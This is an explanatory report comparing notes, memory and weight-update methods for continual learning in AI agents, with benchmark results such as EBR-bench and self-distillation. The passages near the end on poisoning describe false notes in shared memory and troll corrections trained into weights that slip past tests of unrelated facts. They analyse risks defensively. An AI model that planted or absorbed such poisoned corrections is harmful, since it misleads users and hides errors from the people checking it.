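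The lost finance skill is weaker evidence against notes than it appears, because both GEPA and ACE carried one text from task to task and placed it before every question, so lessons about biology could crowd out lessons about finance. A company could save the finance prompt and use it for finance questions. That wouldn't help with the company reports, where the prompts had never captured the pattern.

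### Practising a board game

At the imaginary bank, an evaluator told the agent whether it had succeeded. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which the model must also work out which of its many decisions helped. The model plays an obscure, card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, chosen because models are unlikely to have memorised it. One game covers five in-game days, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The model has the rulebook but must discover the objectives. It plays ten games, knowing that the first eight are practice, and its score is the better of the last two.

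A game produces more text than the context limit allows, normally 250,000 tokens. When the text reaches that limit, the system replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The model can also write and edit files of notes. Because the weights don't change and compaction happens several times per game, a lesson from one game can reach the next only through the summaries and notes.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. Their main weakness was tactical. A day in the game ends when the player's deck runs out, and the player loses cards for each attack or obstacle they fail to deal with. An expert lost about 0.6 cards per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. As a result, the two models got about eight rounds a day, compared with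 the expert's 15. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although they could have used eight practice games to try different ones.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models' poor notes were only part of the problem. The models also struggled to apply good advice from someone else.

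To separate the effect of practice from initial ability, Epoch AI later compared each model's ten-game run with another run of only two games, both of which counted. At first the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. By December, Ou had named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

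A high score can come from a single trick rather than broad improvement. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players bypass much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. An agent can record a trick like this in one line of notes, but it needs judgement in every round to limit the loss of cards.

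For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its researchers' personal and professional networks, and 13 finished. They played through a similar text interface, for $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two, since a person can't start again as a beginner. The players knew their early games wouldn't count, so they may have held back in those games, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI read the game records and found no sign of this. Still, the group was small and the two measures differ, so "almost as much as humans" is a rough comparison.

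### How notes fail

The agent may not find the right note. If a task depends on three notes and a search finds each one 80 per cent of the time, the agent has all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A model doesn't need to search for a fact in its weights, though it may still fail to recall it.

Showing the model every note avoids missing one, but reading them takes computation on every request. Suppose the note about Halvern's function is 50 tokens long. Training an adapter takes about twice as much computation per token as reading, so training three times on a 500-token example takes about as much as reading 3,000 tokens, or reading the note 60 times. Testing the new weights would take far more computation than training them, so a single note would still use less in total well beyond 60 requests. But 2,000 such notes would add 100,000 tokens to every request.

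A longer context doesn't always help the model either. When Epoch AI let the context grow to about 90 per cent of its maximum before compacting it into a summary, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher than with the usual limit, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower. Compaction also carries risks. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which it lost 60 per cent of the facts in a model's context and silently dropped restrictions on the model's behaviour.

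Notes can also contradict one another. Generality Labs, which audited EBR-bench in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. In the bank experiment, the instructions forbade agents to weaken a rule based on a verified answer, so an agent with conflicting evidence had to write a separate note. This keeps good rules from being gradually weakened. But if the bank's policy had changed, which never happened during the experiment, the memory would have held both the old rule and the objection to it until something reconciled them.

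Poisoning remains a danger too. If many agents share a memory, a false note about Halvern's lifts can mislead all of them as soon as it enters the database, without any training. The Memory Company's system filters out malicious notes and lowers the ranking of those that agents report as unhelpful, but the experiment had no attackers. Such a filter would also face the problem of Berg and Falk, since a note's wording doesn't reveal who got the job. A poisoned memory is still easier to repair than poisoned weights, because someone can find the false note and delete it.

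### Does skill have to enter the weights?

Tablan and colleagues conclude that ordinary feedback is "enough for a frozen-weights agent to learn continually". *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that "prompt-based methods alone are insufficient across most regimes".

Much of this disagreement comes from what each group asked its models to learn. The bank's tasks recurred, and the missing knowledge usually fit into one rule. The company reports contained only a weak pattern spread over many filings. A rule as simple as concentrating on the relevant sections could still have made a profit, but GEPA's prompts reduced that profit, so the method failed to find a useful rule that existed. Other skills are harder to put into words. A good player can explain why losing cards is bad but may be unable to write down how to weigh that loss against an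 objective in every position.

Research by Yingying Guo and colleagues, summarised in Japanese by Fukai (2026) in *Guo ら*, points to the same difficulty. In the study, 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games, and most of them moved from grabbing the largest immediate gain towards planning ahead. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief, intermittent progress on the same measures. According to Guo's team, the agents reflected on their play but could not turn their reflections into behaviour they could reuse.

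In some direct comparisons, changing the weights also gave better results than relying on notes alone. In Fallah and colleagues' test of resistance to attacks, self-distillation reached 75 per cent, while keeping earlier feedback in the context did no better than no learning. In the MetaClaw experiment, written instructions improved results, and adding adapter training improved them further.

The December results from EBR-bench are the best evidence on the other side, because the models improved at a long, complicated game without any change to their weights between the first game and the last. In July, Ou and a colleague, Greg Burnham, had wondered whether models might go through a period of being able to use other people's notes but not write useful ones. By December, some models were learning from their own notes. But those were new models, and Epoch AI has observed that more capable models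 take better notes. The ability to learn from notes therefore seems to depend on training, even if each lesson does not. A developer can train that general ability into the weights once, test it thoroughly, and leave particular corrections to the notes.

A note is clearly the better choice for the new name of Halvern's function, because the name is short, exact and likely to change again. An experienced engineer could also write down some of their sense of which parts of the lift-control code are risky to touch, but an agent would probably need to practise on many examples to acquire the rest. So far, the evidence that notes can store what an agent learns from that kind of practice comes from one board game.

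## New methods for updating weights with less damage

Notes can't yet hold everything an agent learns from practice, so researchers are also looking for safer ways to change the weights. Replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and LoRA add a restraint to ordinary fine-tuning. Several newer methods instead change which text the model trains on, which weights it updates or how fast it updates them. Other researchers are trying to keep the network from losing its ability to learn.

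### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and gave each version six general tests. With reinforcement learning, the general scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. The models given ordinary fine-tuning reached a similar level of skill only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

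To find the cause, the researchers used a much smaller network that recognised pictures of clothing and told odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new networks' outputs, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. A trainer can therefore estimate the damage from the new data, without testing every old ability.

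Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60 per cent of the time, correctly in one wording 30 per cent of the time, and correctly in another wording 10 per cent of the time. Rewarding every correct answer equally removes the wrong one and keeps the two wordings in their old ratio of three to one, at 75 and 25 per cent. The KL divergence from the old model is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the model is instead fine-tuned only on examples that use the rarer wording, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the old one. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

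Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data, not because it punishes wrong answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model only on its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. Adding another model's wrong answers to offline training did not reduce forgetting. In the digit experiment, the model forgot even less when fine-tuned on labels chosen to minimise its divergence from the original model than it did with reinforcement learning.

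The researchers don't know why the divergence predicts forgetting, or whether it still does in the largest models. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach a missing fact. If a model gives Tomas Berg's name a probability of one in 10,000, it needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one answer that the trainer can reward.

A company can also prepare a model for later updates. Sabbaghi and colleagues, who measured how helpfulness falls as a model moves away from its starting point, propose a method called Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). During the original reinforcement learning, it maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a set KL distance could have. This leads to the score

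−λ × log(average of e^(−reward/λ))

which penalises uneven results. With λ at 0.5, a model that always earns 0.8 scores 0.80. A model that earns 1 four times out of five and otherwise 0 has the same average reward, but scores only 0.59. When the researchers fine-tuned mathematics models on programming, the one prepared with FRPO kept 22 per cent higher accuracy in mathematics than one prepared in the usual way. The preparation needed no extra computation.

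### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from written examples, without a numerical reward. As in Cursor's training with hints, the model learns from what it can do with extra text in its context. Once someone has confirmed Berg's appointment, the method works like this:

1. The model, acting as the student, sees only the question "Who runs Halvern?" and writes its usual answer, "The chief executive is Ruth Adler."
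2. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question together with the correct answer. At each point in the student's text, it gives a probability to every possible next word. After "The chief executive is", it might give "Tomas" 0.95.
3. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

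Since the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word, the student can learn Berg's name without first producing it. The researchers got the best results by weighting the differences by the teacher's probabilities. This suits new facts because the student initially gives Berg's name almost no probability, so weighting by the student's probabilities would make that error count for very little.

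The main test of new knowledge used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had never seen. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depended on the articles without referring to them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
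| Next-word training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article in the context | 91 | 100 |

Editing methods such as ROME did badly on implied facts, whereas self-distillation did nearly as well as having the article in the context. In a separate experiment, one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill as soon as training moved on to the next.

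Self-distillation required about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. The student model sometimes picked up phrases from the teacher, such as "Based on the text", when it had been given no text to refer to.

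Other studies have had mixed results on how well the method protects old knowledge. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, it badly damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. That test measured recall of separate facts after successive updates, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting mainly through skills and general exams, where performance may be easier to preserve. In Fallah and colleagues' test of resistance to attacks, a model trained by self-distillation lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios as it learned later ones, compared with 8.9 for a model that kept earlier feedback in its context.

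The examples in the disaster and skill experiments came from experts or reliable texts, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy examples and user conversations to future work. A user's complaint often contains less information than such examples. "That's wrong, she left last month" would make the teacher less confident in Adler but wouldn't supply Berg's name. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that give the teacher feedback on the student's finished attempt instead of an example answer. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) varies whether the teacher sees the full solution to a problem, a strategy, a general direction or only the type of problem.

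### Updating a few hundred memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limited the damage by changing very few weights. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its 22 MLPs with a memory layer, a pool of a million slots that each have a key and a value. For every token, the layer performs four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys match best, and the layer combines the values of these slots into its output.

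Training every slot that a new fact used still caused severe forgetting, because some slots help with general tasks such as grammar. The researchers therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search programs use to find words typical of one document but rare in others:

score = slot's share of lookups in the new batch × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a sample of general web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose a slot receives 8 of every 1,000 lookups in a batch about Halvern and is used in 9 of the web text batches. Its score is 0.008 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.037. A second slot receives 40 of every 1,000 lookups but is used in every web text batch, so its score is 0.04 × log(1,001/1,001), which is zero. The trainer updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

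The model learned 1,000 quiz facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. The researchers then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts at least as well. It also forgot much less than with the other two methods when it learned from a stream of Wikipedia paragraphs.

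Part of the difference is due to the update rule. Lin and colleagues used Adam for the two other methods and plain gradient steps for the memory slots, because each method worked best that way. With plain gradient steps, the other two methods forgot less but also learned less. When all three used Adam, the memory method still forgot less than the others.

The scoring formula has a weakness when applied to corrections like Halvern's. When processing general web text, the model would rarely use a slot that helps it recall the company's head office, but it might well use that slot when processing a sentence about the company's chief executive. The slot would then get a high score, and the trainer could overwrite it. The method may therefore protect common knowledge better than other facts about the same obscure subject, and the general-knowledge test would not reveal the difference.

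Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and tests choosing slots by KL divergence. It reports that these models learned quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. In both studies, the models learned factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues hope the approach will also let agents improve at programming, but they haven't shown that a skill fits into so few slots.

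### A fast prompt and slow weights

A model can also store some of what it learns in its prompt and the rest in its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method described earlier, and reinforcement learning. Before each block of six gradient steps, GEPA tests prompts on the current model, and a separate model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and suggests small edits to the prompts. The system keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different problems. The model then attempts each problem with every one of these prompts, and training makes the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely.

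The prompts grow into long lists of warnings about particular mistakes. One prompt, for predicting the output of computer programs, includes an instruction never to insert made-up numbers. The weights can then learn more general habits from attempts that already avoid many of these mistakes.

The next table compares Fast-Slow Training with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ceilings are the scores at which the researchers expect each method to level off, estimated from its progress so far. The last column includes the extra attempts that GEPA makes.

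| Task | Reduction in training steps | Ceiling, ordinary (%) | Ceiling, fast-slow (%) | Saving in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting program output | 3 times fewer | 43.0 | 47.4 | 51% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4 | 49.2 | 16% |
| Searching for evidence | 3 times fewer | 17.3 | 25.0 | 51% |

Each step takes longer, though. On the program task, each step took about twice as long, so using a third as many steps saved only about a third of the time. Reusing GEPA's attempts for training can recover some of the extra time.

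At the machine-learning conference ICML, Tiwari and colleagues reported up to 70 per cent less KL divergence from the original model at the same score. Some of this reduction occurs because part of the skill stays in the prompt. On the program task, the new weights scored 43.1 per cent with the prompt and 25.1 per cent without it, while weights from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1 per cent with no optimised prompt. A company would therefore have to release the prompt with the weights. On mathematics, where the starting model followed instructions poorly, the method did not reduce the divergence.

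The method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in half as many steps when the researchers tested their largest model, which had 32 billion weights, on the evidence task. They also tried medical questions with an AI judge scoring the answers, which is closer to the unreliable feedback a company gets from users. There, the method reduced the number of steps by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.7.

Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of update speeds and keeps the fast memory in the weights. It replaces each MLP with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals as the model reads. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while slower blocks retain it longer. If an update erases something from a fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back.

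The researchers converted Llama 3 models to this design, called Hope, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests of sorting text into a growing number of categories, Hope beat EWC and a model that relied on its context alone. They also taught models to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The context-only model did far worse than when it learned each language separately, while a Hope model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched those separate results.

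A person can read and edit a fast prompt, but not a fast block of weights. The block may be able to store patterns that are hard to put into words, such as the weak signals in company reports. But in one version of Google's design, a block returns to its starting values when its stretch of text ends, so it could not carry a user's correction into the next conversation.

### When a network stops learning

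Repeated training can leave a network less able to learn new things, even if it still remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause occurs in networks whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If an update makes a unit's input always negative, its gradient is also zero, and ordinary training can't reactivate it.

Continual backpropagation, which Richard Sutton and colleagues described in Nature in 2024, periodically resets a few of a network's least useful units. It estimates how useful each unit is from the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes them.

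Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to the summary of an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

Resetting idle units does not by itself prevent forgetting. The two-weight model lost its old answer because the two inputs overlapped, even though neither weight was dead. To prevent forgetting, a method would also have to protect the units that old answers depend on. The same measure of usefulness might help identify those units.

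Tiwari and colleagues found what looks like loss of plasticity in language models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model scored almost zero on the evidence task and stayed there for the rest of a 400-step run. A model first trained with the fast-slow method learned the evidence task nearly as well as one with no earlier training. In another experiment, where the task changed every 200 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the second task, the program task, only from 18.5 to 21.1 per cent. The fast-slow model reached 39.8 per cent.

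But these models may still have been able to learn and only lacked rewards to learn from. The evidence task is so hard that Qwen3-8B initially succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time, which leaves few successful attempts to reward. On the program task, giving the model a better prompt at the start of the stage raised its final score from 20.4 to 34.2 per cent with the same kind of training, so its weights could evidently still change in useful ways. Replay and a KL penalty did not help, and every method retained the first task about equally well, so forgetting wasn't the obstacle either.

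Ordinary reinforcement learning also taught a model with 4 billion weights six simpler tasks in a row, but it levelled off at 80 per cent on the last one, while the fast-slow method reached 99.9 per cent. Commercial models go through several stages of training and still learn in the later ones. Loss of plasticity may therefore be serious for some sequences of tasks and hardly noticeable for others. Tiwari and colleagues did not test continual backpropagation, so their results don't show whether resetting units would have helped.

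### What the methods leave unsolved

The table compares the methods on the five questions a company has to settle before it trains on a correction.

| Question | Self-distillation | Sparse memory | Fast-Slow Training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fix carry over to other questions? | Yes, in the disaster test | To quiz questions in new wordings | Tested on skills, not single corrections | Not its purpose |
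| Does the model keep old abilities? | Mostly, but studies disagree | Much better than LoRA | Smaller changes to the weights on most tasks | Aims to keep the ability to learn |
| Does it detect false feedback? | No | No | No | No |
| What does it cost? | 2.5 times the computation | A model with memory layers | 18–48% more attempts per step, but fewer steps | Tracking how useful each unit is |
| Does it make testing easier? | No | It identifies the changed slots | Only the prompt is readable | No |

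Sparse memory may also help with privacy. If each slot's value has 1,024 two-byte numbers, the old contents of 500 slots take up about 1 MB. A company could save them before the model learned from a user and restore them if the user asked for deletion, as long as no later update had changed the same slots. Nested Learning makes testing harder because the weights keep changing as the model reads.

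None of these methods checks whether a correction is true. If a troll falsely reports that Jonas Falk runs Halvern, a self-distillation teacher whose answers follow the report will train the student to name Falk. Sparse memory could store Falk's name with little effect on anything else, so a test of unrelated facts would be less likely to reveal the error. In Fast-Slow Training, a customer who thanks an agent for a task it failed would reinforce the wrong behaviour in both the prompt and the weights, although someone reading the prompt might notice.

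A small KL divergence isn't evidence that a claim is true either, since learning Falk's name may not require a larger change than learning Berg's. A company would still need outside evidence for each claim before using any of these methods to train a model on it.
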